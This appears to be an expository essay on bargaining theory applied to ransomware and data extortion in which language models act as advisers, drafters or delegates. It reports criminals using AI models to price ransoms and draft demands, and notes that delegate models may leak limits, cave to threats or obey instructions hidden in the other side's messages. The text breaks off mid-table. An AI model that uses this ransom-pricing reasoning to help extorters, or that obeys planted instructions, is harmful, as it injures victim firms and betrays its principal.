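# Adversarial Bargaining When One Side Delegates to a Language Model

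## Adversarial bargaining and the ways a language model can take part

Adversarial bargaining is negotiation in which at least one side gets its power from the harm it can do to the other. A union that can stop a factory bargains this way, and so does a company that can tie up a smaller rival in court. The criminal form is extortion, which means demanding payment in return for not carrying out a wrongful threat. Until recently, a person negotiated for each side.

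That is no longer a safe assumption. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read a stolen balance sheet, suggest a price, write the messages and, if their user lets them, conduct the exchange. In November 2026, Israel National News' *Using AI agent* (2026) described hackers who used an AI agent to work out that an Israeli company could afford about $500,000, draft the demand and plan their answer to the company's much lower counteroffer. Nobody has reported whether the hackers got any money, according to NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language account, *Российский хакер поручил ИИ взломать сеть израильской компании и вести торг* (2026).

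Having a language model negotiate for one side of a hostile negotiation could affect whether the two sides agree, at what price, after how long, and how often anyone starts such a negotiation. Even if the typical price stayed the same, a model might do a good deal of damage by making it worthwhile to extort firms that were once too small to bother with, though it might also help the firms.

### Extortion as a negotiation

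Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so that nobody can read them without a key the attacker holds. The attacker leaves a demand and contact details. A victim that makes contact usually asks for a lower price, the attacker may agree to one, and the exchange ends when the victim pays or one side gives up. In pure data extortion, the attacker copies the files without encrypting them and demands money not to publish them. Many attackers encrypt the files and also threaten to publish them. A victim can test a key it has paid for, but it can never fully check that the attacker has kept a promise not to publish.

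Data extortion without encryption is becoming more common. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found encryption in 78% of the extortion cases it recorded for 2025, compared with roughly 90% or more from 2021 to 2024. GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026) attributes the shift largely to logistics. Encryption requires tools and key management, makes an intrusion easier to detect, and adds little leverage against a victim with good backups. Backups don't prevent extorters from publishing stolen data. The shift probably makes language models more useful to extorters, since much of the work that remains after the theft is reading and writing to find damaging documents, set a price for them and negotiate with the victim.

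*The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) breaks a ransomware negotiation into six decisions. The attacker decides whether to negotiate or post a fixed price, and the victim decides whether to reply. The attacker then decides whether to offer a discount, and how large a one. The victim pays or refuses, and the attacker either keeps to the deal or demands more. In 481 attacks on organisations between 2019 and 2023, taken from police files and the records of an incident response company, 119 victims paid, or about a quarter. Hack and Wu, analysts at the security company Fox-IT, found a lower rate in 2019 data on a single type of ransomware, where 116 of 681 victims paid. Neither sample is random, but in both most victims did not pay. An extorter with a model can therefore earn more either by raising the price for the minority who pay or by getting more victims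 to pay.

The second is probably harder than it looks. Meurs and colleagues also studied 237 published negotiation transcripts and found that no victim paid when the two sides exchanged ten messages or fewer, while nearly half paid when they exchanged more than a hundred. They interpreted sustained engagement as the main driver of settlement. But victims who intend to pay have good reason to keep talking, and those with working backups have little reason to start, so using a model to send more messages would not necessarily lead to more payments.

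### Limits, the range between them, and impasse

The following example applies throughout. An extorter has copied a firm's files. The firm would pay at most $300,000 to stop their publication, and the extorter could sell them elsewhere for $20,000.

These two amounts are the parties' reservation prices. A reservation price is the most a payer would pay or the least a demander would accept. Each side's disagreement outcome is what it gets if they reach no deal, which is the $20,000 sale for the extorter and publication and its consequences for the firm. The amounts between the two reservation prices form the bargaining range, which is $280,000 wide here. Both sides prefer any price inside it to no deal.

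If they settle at a price *p*, the firm is better off than with no deal by $300,000 − *p*, and the extorter by *p* − $20,000. The two gains add up to $280,000 at any price. At $160,000 each side gains $140,000; at $250,000 the extorter gains $230,000 and the firm only $50,000. Haggling within the range therefore only moves money from one side to the other. The sides can also fail to agree even though a range exists, for instance if the extorter insists on $320,000 because it believes the firm is bluffing. A negotiation that ends without agreement is called an impasse, and here it means the two sides together forgo the $280,000.

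The firm's "gain" from a settlement is a gain only compared with publication. The bargaining range exists only because of the theft, before which the firm would have paid this stranger nothing. A firm that settles at $160,000 is still $160,000 poorer than it was the day before the break-in. A deal that both parties prefer can also be bad for everyone else. Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova (2017) observe in *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* that each refusal to pay protects other potential victims by making the crime less profitable. A higher rate of agreement, which most studies of negotiation would treat as success, therefore cannot simply count as success here.

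Reservation prices depend on more than the value of the files. In Hernandez-Castro and colleagues' account, a victim who values her files at $500 and trusts the criminals to return them would pay up to $500, while one who values them at $1,000 but expects nothing back may pay nothing. The firm's $300,000 limit already accounts for the chance that the extorter will publish anyway. The extorter's minimum can also exceed the resale value of the files. Meurs and colleagues suggest that some attackers turn down low offers to protect their reputation with later victims. If the extorter in the example refused anything under $350,000 for that reason, no amount of skill could produce a deal unless one side's limit changed first.

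The division also depends on who may make offers. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues compare bargaining in which the two sides take turns making offers with a single take-it-or-leave-it demand from the extorter. If the extorter knows the victim's limit and can commit to the price, in theory it will demand just under that limit, or nearly $300,000 here. But people in experiments often reject offers they find unfair, even when doing so leaves them worse off, so the researchers expect a prudent extorter to ask for somewhat less.

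### Threats, warnings and lawful pressure

In a threat, the speaker announces harm they will choose to do if the other side refuses, while in a warning they announce harm that will happen anyway. Extorters tend to blur the distinction. Publication of the files is a threat, because the extorter decides whether it happens. But the firm's duty to notify regulators or customers often arises from the theft itself, and payment does not remove it. The firm should count only the harm that payment can prevent in its reservation price. If it also included $50,000 of unavoidable legal costs, it would be prepared to pay $350,000 for something worth $300,000 to it.

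Strikes and lawsuits also involve threats, reservation prices and disagreement outcomes, and they can also end in impasse. They differ from extortion in what is threatened. Workers may generally withhold their labour and a claimant may go to court, while an extorter offers to refrain from something they had no right to do, though the line is harder to draw in some cases of blackmail. The same bargaining theory applies to both lawful and criminal disputes, so researchers can learn something about criminal disputes from experiments on lawful ones. The overlap also makes it harder to get a model to help with lawful disputes but not criminal ones.

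A hostage or barricade crisis fits the scheme less well. Someone holding a family member at gunpoint, or alone behind a locked door with a weapon, may be angry, frightened or suicidal, and may want nothing that anyone could offer. There may then be no bargaining range to divide. Police negotiators often try to slow events down and keep the person talking, and they judge the result by who comes out alive. Some hostage-takers do make demands, and a kidnapping for ransom is ordinary extortion with a person in place of the files, but it is a mistake to assume at the outset that a crisis is of that sort.

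### Adviser, drafter, delegate

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf a negotiation takes place. A model can work for its principal as an adviser, which recommends moves; as a drafter, which writes the messages; or as a delegate, which bargains by itself. These roles differ in how much a person still decides. The principal can ignore an adviser's recommendations and can read a drafter's messages before sending them, but a delegate can make or refuse an offer before anyone has reviewed it.

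The best-documented criminal uses are advising and drafting. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used the company's model Claude in a data extortion campaign that affected at least 17 organisations. Claude analysed stolen financial records to set ransom amounts and wrote the notes, which demanded between $75,000 and $500,000. It also listed other ways to profit from the same data, including selling it to other criminals. These alternatives affect the extorter's disagreement outcome, which is what the extorter gets if the victim refuses to pay. Anthropic does not report how much the victims paid, so it is unclear how much difference Claude made.

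In other cases the evidence is more indirect. GuidePoint Security believes that a group called FulcrumSec used a model during a negotiation to work out how records in a victim's very complicated databases fitted together. Its investigators inferred this from the short time available and the quality of the analysis, which was better than they had seen from the group before. This is consistent with FulcrumSec's own claim, reported by Lawfare, that it used a key stolen from a victim to pay for ChatGPT to summarise that victim's data. GuidePoint also reports that DragonForce, a larger group, told victims it had lawyers on staff. The company thinks the "lawyer" is a language model, which is plausible, but DragonForce could also have invented the lawyer without using a model.

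The evidence on drafting has a similar weakness. S-RM, a consultancy that responds to cyberattacks, noticed that established ransomware groups wrote more polished messages and negotiated more deliberately in 2025. Language models appear to be the reason, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026). But the same summary notes that English-speaking groups were prominent that year, and they would be expected to write fluent English with or without a model.

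Documented cases of delegates are rarer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Group Uses AI Chatbot to Intensify Pressure on Victims* reported that in June 2025 a new criminal service called GLOBAL GROUP put AI chatbots into the web panel where its customers negotiate with victims, to automate the conversation and add pressure. Such a chatbot is a delegate only if it can agree to a lower price without asking a person. If it only greets the victim and repeats a price that a person has set, it is closer to an automated drafter.

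All of these examples come from the extorter's side, partly because security companies and model providers investigate attackers, while a firm that asked a model how to answer a ransom demand has little reason to announce it. Victims could use a model in the same roles. The firm in the example could have an adviser estimate what publication would cost, and so set its limit before the first message. A drafter could keep panic and any hint of the $300,000 out of the firm's replies. A delegate could answer through the night, with authority to offer up to $60,000. Insurers and professional negotiators could use the same tools on the firm's behalf. When both sides have a model, some of the advantages may cancel out, but there is no reason to expect that all of them will.

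### What a model might change

Bargaining power has several sources, and a model could affect each in a different way:

- Patience, which depends on what delay costs each side. A model can wait indefinitely, but its principal may have a deadline.
- Commitment, meaning a step that makes it costly or impossible to back down from a threat, offer or refusal. A firm might give a delegate a ceiling of $100,000 that nobody can raise during the talks. This helps only if the extorter believes it.
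- Information about the other side's limit. An extorter who finds the figure of $300,000 in the stolen files has no reason to open at $50,000.
- Pressure, through fear, urgency or shame. It can push a firm past the limit it set when it was calm, and a model might apply it or help someone withstand it.
- The cost of bargaining. A victim who would pay at most $2,000 may not repay a week of a skilled criminal's time. If a model does most of the work, the same victim may be worth pursuing.
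- Skill in choosing an opening figure, in timing concessions and in recognising when the other side really will walk away.

Skill, pressure and easier bargaining affect different parts of the outcome. Better skill mainly moves the price within the range both sides would accept, or saves a deal that clumsy bargaining would have lost. Pressure can shift the range itself. When bargaining takes less time and effort, the number of negotiations may increase without any change to the price in each one, and an experiment with one buyer and one seller would miss that increase.

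All six assume that the model works for the side that sent it, and it may not. A delegate could reveal its principal's limit, settle too early because it tends to be agreeable, or follow instructions that the other side has hidden in a message. It could also stop halfway because its provider's rules forbid the task. The firm in the example would be better off with no delegate than with a fluent one that reveals the $300,000 figure in its second message.

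## Patience and who loses by waiting

Delay usually hurts one side of a negotiation more than the other. The extorter in the example may be able to wait a month while the firm can barely last a week. If both sides know this, the extorter can ask for more, and it may not have to wait at all, because the prospect of delay is enough to raise the price.

### Rubinstein's alternating offers

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) gives the standard account of how patience affects bargaining. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money until one accepts the other's proposal, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each player has a discount factor, δ, which is the fraction of a deal's value left to that player after one round of delay. To a player with a δ of 0.90, $100 in the next round is worth $90 now. The players know each other's limits and discount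 factors, and they care only about money.

Call the whole sum 1. Let *x* be the share player 1 keeps when player 1 proposes, and *y* the share player 2 keeps when player 2 proposes. If player 2 refuses an offer, the best it can do is make its own proposal in the next round and keep *y*, which is worth δ₂*y* now. Player 1 therefore has to offer exactly δ₂*y*, and keeps *x* = 1 − δ₂*y*. The same reasoning from the other side gives *y* = 1 − δ₁*x*. Putting the second equation into the first gives *x* = 1 − δ₂ + δ₁δ₂*x*, and so

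*x* = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

Rubinstein proved that this is the only division the players can reach if both act in their own interest at every stage. Player 2 accepts it at once. Player 2 could threaten to hold out for more, but player 1 would not believe the threat, because player 2 would lose more by carrying it out than it could gain.

In the example the extorter proposes first and the sum is the $280,000 bargaining range. With discount factors of 0.95 for the extorter and 0.90 for the firm, the extorter's share is 0.10 / 0.145, or 69%. That comes to about $193,000, and adding the $20,000 the extorter could get elsewhere makes a ransom of $213,000. Other discount factors give very different prices:

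| Extorter's discount factor | Firm's discount factor | Extorter's share of the range | Ransom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 69% | $213,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 51% | $164,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 92% | $277,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50% | $161,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 17% | $67,000 |

The price depends mainly on how the two sides' losses from delay compare. In the first row, the firm loses 10% and the extorter 5% with each round of delay, and the extorter gets roughly two-thirds. Who makes the first offer matters much less. If the firm did, with the same discount factors, it would pay about $203,000.

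Hernandez-Castro and colleagues apply this formula to ransomware and conclude that the ransom will be close to the victim's limit, almost regardless of the victim's own patience. They reason that criminals have other victims to work on, so criminals lose little from a week's delay and their discount factor is close to 1. But the conclusion holds only if the victim is clearly less patient than the criminals. If both discount factors are 0.99, the two sides split the range almost evenly. A firm whose systems still work, and whose only worry is publication, may be nearly as able to wait as the extorter.

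*Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) models extortion by encryption, replacing discount factors with downtime losses that mount during the talks. A firm that has been offline for three weeks has already suffered much of the damage that a key could have prevented, so it will pay less for the key. The extorter in this model does not mind waiting in itself, but it still loses by waiting because the key loses value. If losses mount steadily and the extorter would settle for very little, theory predicts that even an extorter that can wait forever will open by demanding only about half of the total loss the firm would suffer without a key.

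### Talks that may collapse

A side can also lose by waiting if the talks might end before there is a deal. Police may seize the extorter's servers, or a journalist may publish the story first. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two versions of the alternating-offers game. In one the players hurry because they discount the future, and in the other because each refusal might end the negotiation for good. Each version has a single equilibrium. As the pressure to settle becomes very small, that equilibrium approaches a form of the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. In the breakdown version this is an even split, or $160,000 in the example, provided both sides care only about the money they can expect. A side that is more afraid of risk gets less. In the discounting version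 the more patient side keeps its advantage.

Suppose neither side minds delay, but each refusal brings a 5% chance that the talks collapse. Both sides then bargain as if their discount factor were 0.95, and the ransom is $164,000, as in the second row of the table. If the same 5% risk is added to the original discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, the ransom falls from $213,000 to about $198,000. Both sides face the same risk, so the extorter's greater patience helps it less.

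Rasmusen points out in *Back to Bargaining Basics* that even infinitely patient players want to settle quickly when bargaining might break down. This applies to language models too. A delegate's ability to exchange messages for months doesn't prevent an outside event, such as the police arriving in the second week, from ending the negotiation.

### Whether a tireless agent is a patient one

Patience can mean stamina, the ability to keep reading and answering messages without getting tired or careless. It can also mean the ability to bear the consequences of not having a deal yet. A language model supplies stamina for little money, but the principal still bears the consequences of delay.

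The best theoretical case for treating the two as the same comes from another version of Rubinstein's game, in which neither player discounts the future but each pays a fixed cost per round. If the first proposer's cost is lower than the other player's, the first proposer takes everything. If it is higher, the first proposer gets only the amount that one round costs the other player. In the example, if a round cost the extorter $100 and the firm $101, the firm would pay $300,000. If the costs were swapped, it would pay $20,100. Labour is such a cost, so a firm that used a model to make its rounds slightly cheaper than the extorter's would save almost the whole range.

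It would be unwise to count on this, because the result holds only if nothing else makes delay costly. Suppose the discount factors are again 0.95 and 0.90, and that each further round also costs the firm $500 in staff time. With both kinds of cost in the game, the $500 adds only about $3,400 to the ransom, which is what the firm would save by having a model do the work. Raising the firm's discount factor to 0.95, perhaps by restoring some systems from backups, would save it nearly $50,000. But if both factors were 0.99, the same $500 would add about $25,000. Removing the staff cost is therefore worth most when neither side is in a hurry, as may happen when an extorter has copied files without encrypting them. If both sides had the same labour costs and both used models to remove them, the ransom would hardly change.

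Answering faster does not help much either. Shorter rounds reduce what each side loses per round, but not how much one side loses relative to the other. If replies became instantaneous, the $213,000 ransom would fall only to about $208,000, because the extorter would lose the benefit of going first.

Real deadlines differ in whom they hurt. Halted production mostly hurts the firm, and Zhang and colleagues cite an average downtime of 24 days after a ransomware attack. A legal deadline for reporting the theft can put pressure on both sides. The firm may hurry if it hopes to settle before it has to tell customers. But once customers know, the extorter has less left to threaten, and the firm's limit may drop from $300,000 to, say, $220,000, so the extorter also has a reason to settle before the deadline. Only the extorter fears arrest, and using a model does not remove that fear, because the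 police are looking for the person who will collect the money.

A model could still help a firm whose impatience comes mostly from exhaustion. A manager who has slept four hours in three days may agree to $250,000 just to end the negotiation. In the formula, that manager has a lower discount factor than the firm's finances justify. A model that takes over some of the work, as an adviser or drafter, might close that gap. No experiment seems to have tested this.

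### How models and people treat delay

A model acting as a delegate may itself be impatient. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues at Google (2024) tried to measure this in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* by having two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargain as buyer and seller. The seller always opened, and each agent knew the other's limit. The seller's minimum was $1,000, and the buyer's maximum ranged from $1,000 to $2,900. Instead of giving the agents discount factors, the researchers either told both to be patient or told both that they were busy and should close quickly, even at a slightly worse price.

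When the range was at least $1,000 wide, the seller got about 63% of it if both agents had instructions to be patient and about 78% if both had instructions to hurry. For two equally patient players, Rubinstein's formula reduces to 1 / (1 + δ), so these shares correspond to discount factors of about 0.59 and 0.28. The instructions changed the bargains in the direction the theory predicts.

It is less clear that the instructions changed anything like patience. Delay did not reduce the agents' payoffs in this experiment, so an agent seeking only the best price should have had a discount factor of 1 in both conditions. The agents told to hurry were also told to accept worse prices, and they may just have followed that instruction. Because Deng and colleagues always changed both sides together, they did not test whether a patient agent does better against a hurried one.

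Even so, 0.59 is low for agents instructed to be patient. Suppose the firm in the example, whose real discount factor is 0.90, sent a delegate that bargained as if the factor were 0.59. Against an extorter at 0.95, the formula gives a ransom of about $281,000, compared with $213,000 if the delegate were as patient as the firm. A firm should not assume that a delegate is patient because it never gets tired, though Gemini 1.0 Ultra is an old model and newer ones may well behave differently.

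A more recent experiment, *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), studied bargaining in which delay reduced the value of a deal. At a University of Osaka laboratory, 78 people each played ten bargaining games over 100 points. A third played against other people. The rest played against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and for half of these the model's earnings could go toward another participant's pay. Each game had at most three stages, with the first player proposing in stages 1 and 3 and the second player in stage 2. With each stage of delay, a deal's value fell to 60% of its previous level for the first player and 40% for the second. If they failed to agree in stage 3, both got nothing.

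The theoretical prediction comes from working backwards. In stage 3 the first player could demand all 100 points, which are worth 60 to that player in stage 2. The second player would therefore offer 60 in stage 2 and keep 40, which are worth 16 to the second player in stage 1. So the first player should open by offering 16 and keeping 84.

Both people and the model left most of their theoretical advantage unused in their opening offers. People's opening offers averaged 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to the model. The model offered exactly 40 in 253 of its 260 openings. This restraint may have been sensible, since even offers around 40 were sometimes refused. People accepted about 86% of offers below 50, whether from a person or the model. When the model's earnings could go to another participant, they accepted 98%.

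In the condition where its earnings went to nobody, the model refused 20 offers from people and then made counteroffers that gave the other side 58 points on average. The 42 points it kept were worth less than 17 after the delay. In all 20 cases it would have earned more by accepting the original offer. People often did the same, and some of them may have been willing to give up earnings to punish an unfair offer. But a delegate that refuses a deal and then asks for a worse one only loses money for a principal who wants the best price.

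Fu and colleagues studied fairness towards machines and kept the discount factors the same throughout. About 88% of games ended in the first stage, so players' patience was rarely tested. They mention an earlier experiment by Heggedal and McKay (2024), in which changing the discount factors had only small and mixed effects. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave players unequal discount factors, also found that fairness and learning from earlier rounds affected the outcome. Rubinstein's formula is therefore a better guide to which side delay favours than to how many dollars that side gains.

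### What delay did to real ransoms

Between 1575 and 1692, Spanish missions sailed to Algiers to buy back people whom Barbary pirates had captured and sold into slavery. Notaries accompanied them and recorded each ransom. In 1667, for instance, the ransom for Juan Antonio Sandier of Valladolid, aged 41, was 160 pesos after 15 months in captivity. *Pirates of the Mediterranean* (Ambrus, Chaney and Salitskiy, 2018) uses more than 4,000 of these records to study how delay affected the price.

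In a simple comparison, each extra year in captivity went with a ransom about 1% lower. This could be misleading, because the missions may have left the captives they valued least until last, and owners who asked too much may have had to wait longer. Ambrus and colleagues therefore looked for delays unrelated to a captive's value. News and money travelled slowly in Spain, so captives whose homes were far from the ports and cities where missions assembled tended to wait longer. Using only this part of the delay, the researchers estimate that an extra year lowered the ransom by roughly 6 to 8%. Being a year older when captured lowered it by only about 1%, so ageing explains little of the fall. They also found no sign that distant families sent less money.

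The explanation they favour differs from Rubinstein's. The captives' owners did not know how much the Spanish would pay. Waiting is harder on a buyer who badly wants a captive back, so a buyer who waits probably has a low limit, and the owner lowers the price. The missions understood this and had instructions to delay and to pretend not to be interested in the captives they most wanted.

The tactic worked, but slowly. On a ransom of 160 pesos, an 8% reduction saved about 13 pesos and meant another year of slavery for the captive. Ambrus and colleagues estimate that the Spanish side kept 54% of the total gains from trade and the owners 32%, while delay destroyed the remaining 14%.

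If waiting signals a low limit, using a model to write the messages could weaken that signal. Slow replies suggest a low limit only if the delay hurts the sender, and an extorter who suspects that software is writing the messages has less reason to infer one. A firm that leaves its factory idle for another week still sends a convincing signal, even if a model writes its messages.

Modern evidence is less clear. De Groot, Rablen and Shortland (2012), in *Barrgh-gaining with Somali Pirates*, analysed 179 hijackings and found that ransoms were highest after negotiations of intermediate length and relatively low after short or very long ones. This correlation may not be causal, since the owner of an old ship may have had both less to pay and less reason to hurry. Ambrus and colleagues review studies of strikes, which found at best a fragile link between longer disputes and lower wage settlements.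 The ransomware finding that long exchanges more often end in payment concerns whether victims pay, not how much.

Waiting cost both sides money off Somalia. Hiiraan Online (2012) describes cargo spoiling and ships lying unused while the pirates had to feed the crew, guard the vessel and supply themselves with qat, a stimulant leaf. Even so, the average time that released ships had been held rose from three months in 2008 to 13 months in 2012, according to Marine Link's *Financial Aspects of Piracy Explained* (2013). Nautilus' *How to Negotiate Like—or Against—a Pirate* recounts that, over roughly the same period, naval patrols and armed guards made hijackings harder and more expensive, and the pirates responded by bargaining harder over the ships they did capture. With less chance of taking another ship, they had more reason to hold out for a good price on the one they had.

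## Commitment and the credibility of threats

A patient extorter can still do badly against a firm that cannot give in. If the firm in the example really cannot pay more than $60,000, the extorter gains nothing by waiting for $200,000 and does best to take the $60,000, which is still three times what the files would fetch elsewhere. It is hard for the firm to get into that position and to convince the extorter that it has.

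### The power to bind oneself

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a bargainer can gain power by giving up freedom of choice. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer gains little by announcing that he will pay only $16,000, because the seller expects him to go higher. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller can see the bet and prefers $16,000 to no sale, the buyer gets the house for $16,000.

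An agent can also make a commitment credible. The buyer might be an agent whose board has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. Schelling also considers agents with interests of their own. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the driver it insures, because it has a reputation to protect for later accident claims.

Schelling identified three ways a commitment can fail. If the other side cannot see it, the bargainer gives up flexibility without influencing them. If a buyer commits by betting a third party that he will not pay above a certain price, the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. And if the two sides bargain by post and each signs a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives, the offers may be incompatible and prevent a sale.

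Most real commitments are also weaker than the bet. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, models them as costs of conceding that depend on what each side has demanded. In this model, bargainers who are familiar with each other agree at once. As conceding becomes very costly, they reach the Kalai solution, which divides the gains in a fixed proportion. An extorter and its victim are usually strangers, so they may be more likely to deadlock.

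### Why an extorter would carry out a threat

Once the firm has refused to pay, publishing the files earns the extorter nothing and may spoil the $20,000 sale. Rejecting a low offer is just as hard to justify, because a final offer of $30,000 is worth $10,000 more to the extorter than the sale. A firm that expected the extorter to always reason this way would never offer much more than $20,000.

Reinhard Selten's *A Simple Game Model of Kidnapping* (1977) makes a kidnapper's threat credible by allowing for anger. The kidnapper demands a ransom *D*, the family offers *C*, and the kidnapper either accepts and frees the hostage or kills the hostage. Killing earns nothing and brings a heavier punishment if the police catch the kidnapper, so a calm kidnapper would accept any offer. But if the offer is below the demand, the kidnapper may lose control and kill the hostage, with probability *a*(1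 − *C*/*D*), where *a* is between 0 and 1.

If the hostage's life is worth *w* to the family, it chooses the offer that minimises its expected loss. It pays a modest demand in full. Beyond a certain point, a higher demand leads to a lower offer, because each extra dollar the family adds then does less to calm the kidnapper. The kidnapper therefore does best by demanding exactly

*D* = *w* × *a* / (1 + *a*)

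With a *w* of $300,000, this is about $27,000 when *a* is 0.1, $100,000 when it is 0.5 and $150,000 when it is 1. A kidnapper who never lost control would get nothing. Schelling similarly notes that a man who threatens to stab himself on someone's porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

Ryan, Fokker and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation*, adapt Selten's model to attacks on large organisations. The attacker abandons the talks with probability 1 − (*C*/*R*)^*a*, where *R* is its demand and *a* can now be any positive number. They allow for more aggression than Selten did because refusing to decrypt files is easier than killing someone. The victim's best counteroffer is again its limit times *a* / (1 + *a*), for any demand at least that high. If *a* is 1, the firm in the example should offer $150,000. An attacker that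 demanded $300,000 would get the same offer but would walk away from it half the time.

An attacker with perfect information would therefore open at $150,000 and settle immediately. Real attackers usually open higher and haggle, which Ryan and colleagues attribute to the attackers' uncertainty about what the victim's data is worth.

An extorter may reject a low offer out of anger or to protect its reputation with later victims, but reputation makes a threat credible only if there are more victims to come. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues point out that if everyone knew which victim would be the last, the extorter would have no reason to be tough with that one. It would then have no reputation to protect when dealing with the victim before, and so on back to the first. This is the chain-store paradox. Some uncertainty about when the attacks will end, or about whether the extorter is stubborn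 by nature, can prevent the unravelling.

An extorter's reputation also depends on future victims finding out what happened. Schelling notes that a bargainer can stake a reputation on a price only if both the first offer and the final outcome are public. Ransom settlements are normally private, but professional negotiators partly make up for this because they deal with the same groups repeatedly and, according to Ryan and colleagues, can estimate how aggressive and reliable each group is. An extorter's reputation may therefore matter most with victims who hire negotiators.

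An extorter also has to convince the victim that payment will help. *Should the Ransomware be Paid?* (Fang, Xu and Zhao, 2020) describes an earlier model by Caporusso and colleagues in which an attacker does better to delete the files than to release them, even after the victim has paid. Its own model includes "fake" attackers who never intend to return anything.

### Fixed prices and discounts

The Coase conjecture concerns a seller that cannot commit to keeping its price high. Customers who expect a price cut wait for it, which forces the seller to start lower. Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson showed in 1986 that, under certain conditions, the opening price falls towards the least that any customer would pay as the time between offers approaches zero.

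Suppose half of an extorter's victims would pay up to $300,000 and half up to $100,000, and the extorter cannot tell which is which. If it always holds out for just under $300,000, it gets that from each victim in the first half and $20,000 from selling the files of each victim in the second, an average of nearly $160,000 per victim. Now suppose victims expect it to drop to $100,000 one round after a refusal. A victim with a limit of $300,000 could then gain $200,000 by waiting. At a discount factor of 0.90, that is worth $180,000 now, so the victim will pay no more than $120,000 at the start. An extorter with a discount factor of 0.95 that opens at $120,000 and then drops to $100,000 averages only about $107,500 per victim.

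Hernandez-Castro and colleagues used this reasoning in 2017 to argue that ransomware groups should fix a price and refuse to negotiate. They cited tests by the security company F-Secure, in which an employee complained to four groups that the price was too high; three offered a discount, and the fourth, Cerber, did not. They expected Cerber's approach to prove more profitable and to spread.

By contrast, Ryan and colleagues were by 2021 describing attackers on large organisations who made large demands and were typically willing to reduce them. They explain that haggling with many victims over small ransoms is not worth the effort, whereas a large ransom justifies it. The Coase argument is also weaker when each victim receives a different demand, because a firm can infer little from another firm's discount about what it could get itself. And if an extorter opens at $400,000 and settles at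 $200,000, its commitment has not necessarily failed. It may have expected to settle there from the start, with a firm minimum of $200,000 that victims never see.

A fast delegate could make the extorter's problem worse. If a model can send another offer within seconds, the victim has less to lose by waiting for the next one. A delegate that cannot make another offer would help the extorter. If GLOBAL GROUP's chatbot could only repeat a price that a person had set, it might be a better commitment device than one with authority to bargain.

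### Whether a delegate is a commitment

The case for using a model as a commitment device assumes that the model will not change its position, that the other side knows this, and that the principal cannot quietly intervene. If any of these assumptions is false, the model's firmness gives the principal little advantage.

A firm cannot safely assume that its model will hold its position. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models tried during the design of its experiments seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Others, including strong ones for their time, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to harmful ones. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. But a firm that does not know how its model responds to threats could end up in a deadlock or make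 a needless payment. An opponent may also be able to talk a model out of its instructions.

The firm could put the limit outside the model, in payment software that rejects any transfer above $100,000, so that the limit would hold regardless of what the model wrote. But a simple program would do as well as a language model here, and perhaps better. Schelling observed that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate person. The same may be true of a model that can discuss every argument put to it.

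Even a firm limit must be visible to the other side to influence it. In *Observable Contracts* (1991), Fershtman, Judd and Kalai studied principals who send agents to play a game for them under contracts that everyone can see. They found that these contracts can support a wide range of efficient outcomes that the principals could not have sustained by playing themselves. For example, a seller could promise to pay its agent only for obtaining a certain price. A buyer who saw the contract would know that the agent had no reason to accept less.

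Michael Katz's *Game-Playing Agents* (1991) considers contracts that the other side cannot see. A secret instruction cannot change what the opponent expects, so the principal chooses the instruction that best answers the opponent's likely behaviour. The opponent anticipates this. In the simplest cases, the possible outcomes are the same as if the principals played for themselves. Katz also found exceptions, in which ordinary principal-agent problems, such as the agent's dislike of risk, affect how the agent plays.

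Ransom negotiations with language models look much more like Katz's case. The extorter sees only messages, so it cannot read the model's instructions or check that nobody will rewrite them in an hour. A model can claim a $100,000 limit as easily as a person can, and extorters have presumably heard that claim before.

The firm could try to make its limit visible, for instance by having a well-known insurer run the delegate under published rules. An extorter would find this harder because it is usually anonymous and no court or auditor will certify its instructions, so it has to rely mainly on its reputation.

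The principal's ability to step in may be the hardest problem to solve. An extorter that runs into a rigid delegate can write to the chief executive, just as Schelling's seller could go to the third party and have the bet cancelled. The firm could refuse to read such messages, and Schelling notes that a party has an advantage if others know it can't be reached. But a company in a crisis can hardly stop its directors from reading their email. The firm would be more convincing if it gave someone else control of the money, though it would still have to stop itself from finding money elsewhere.

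### When both sides may be immovable

Suppose the firm can lock in a maximum payment of $60,000 and the extorter can lock in a minimum of $260,000. Each decides whether to do so without seeing the other's choice. If neither does, they would settle at $160,000.

| | Extorter stays flexible | Extorter locks in |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays flexible | $160,000 ransom; each gains $140,000 | $260,000 ransom; firm gains $40,000, extorter $240,000 |
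| Firm locks in | $60,000 ransom; firm gains $240,000, extorter $40,000 | Impasse; neither gains anything |

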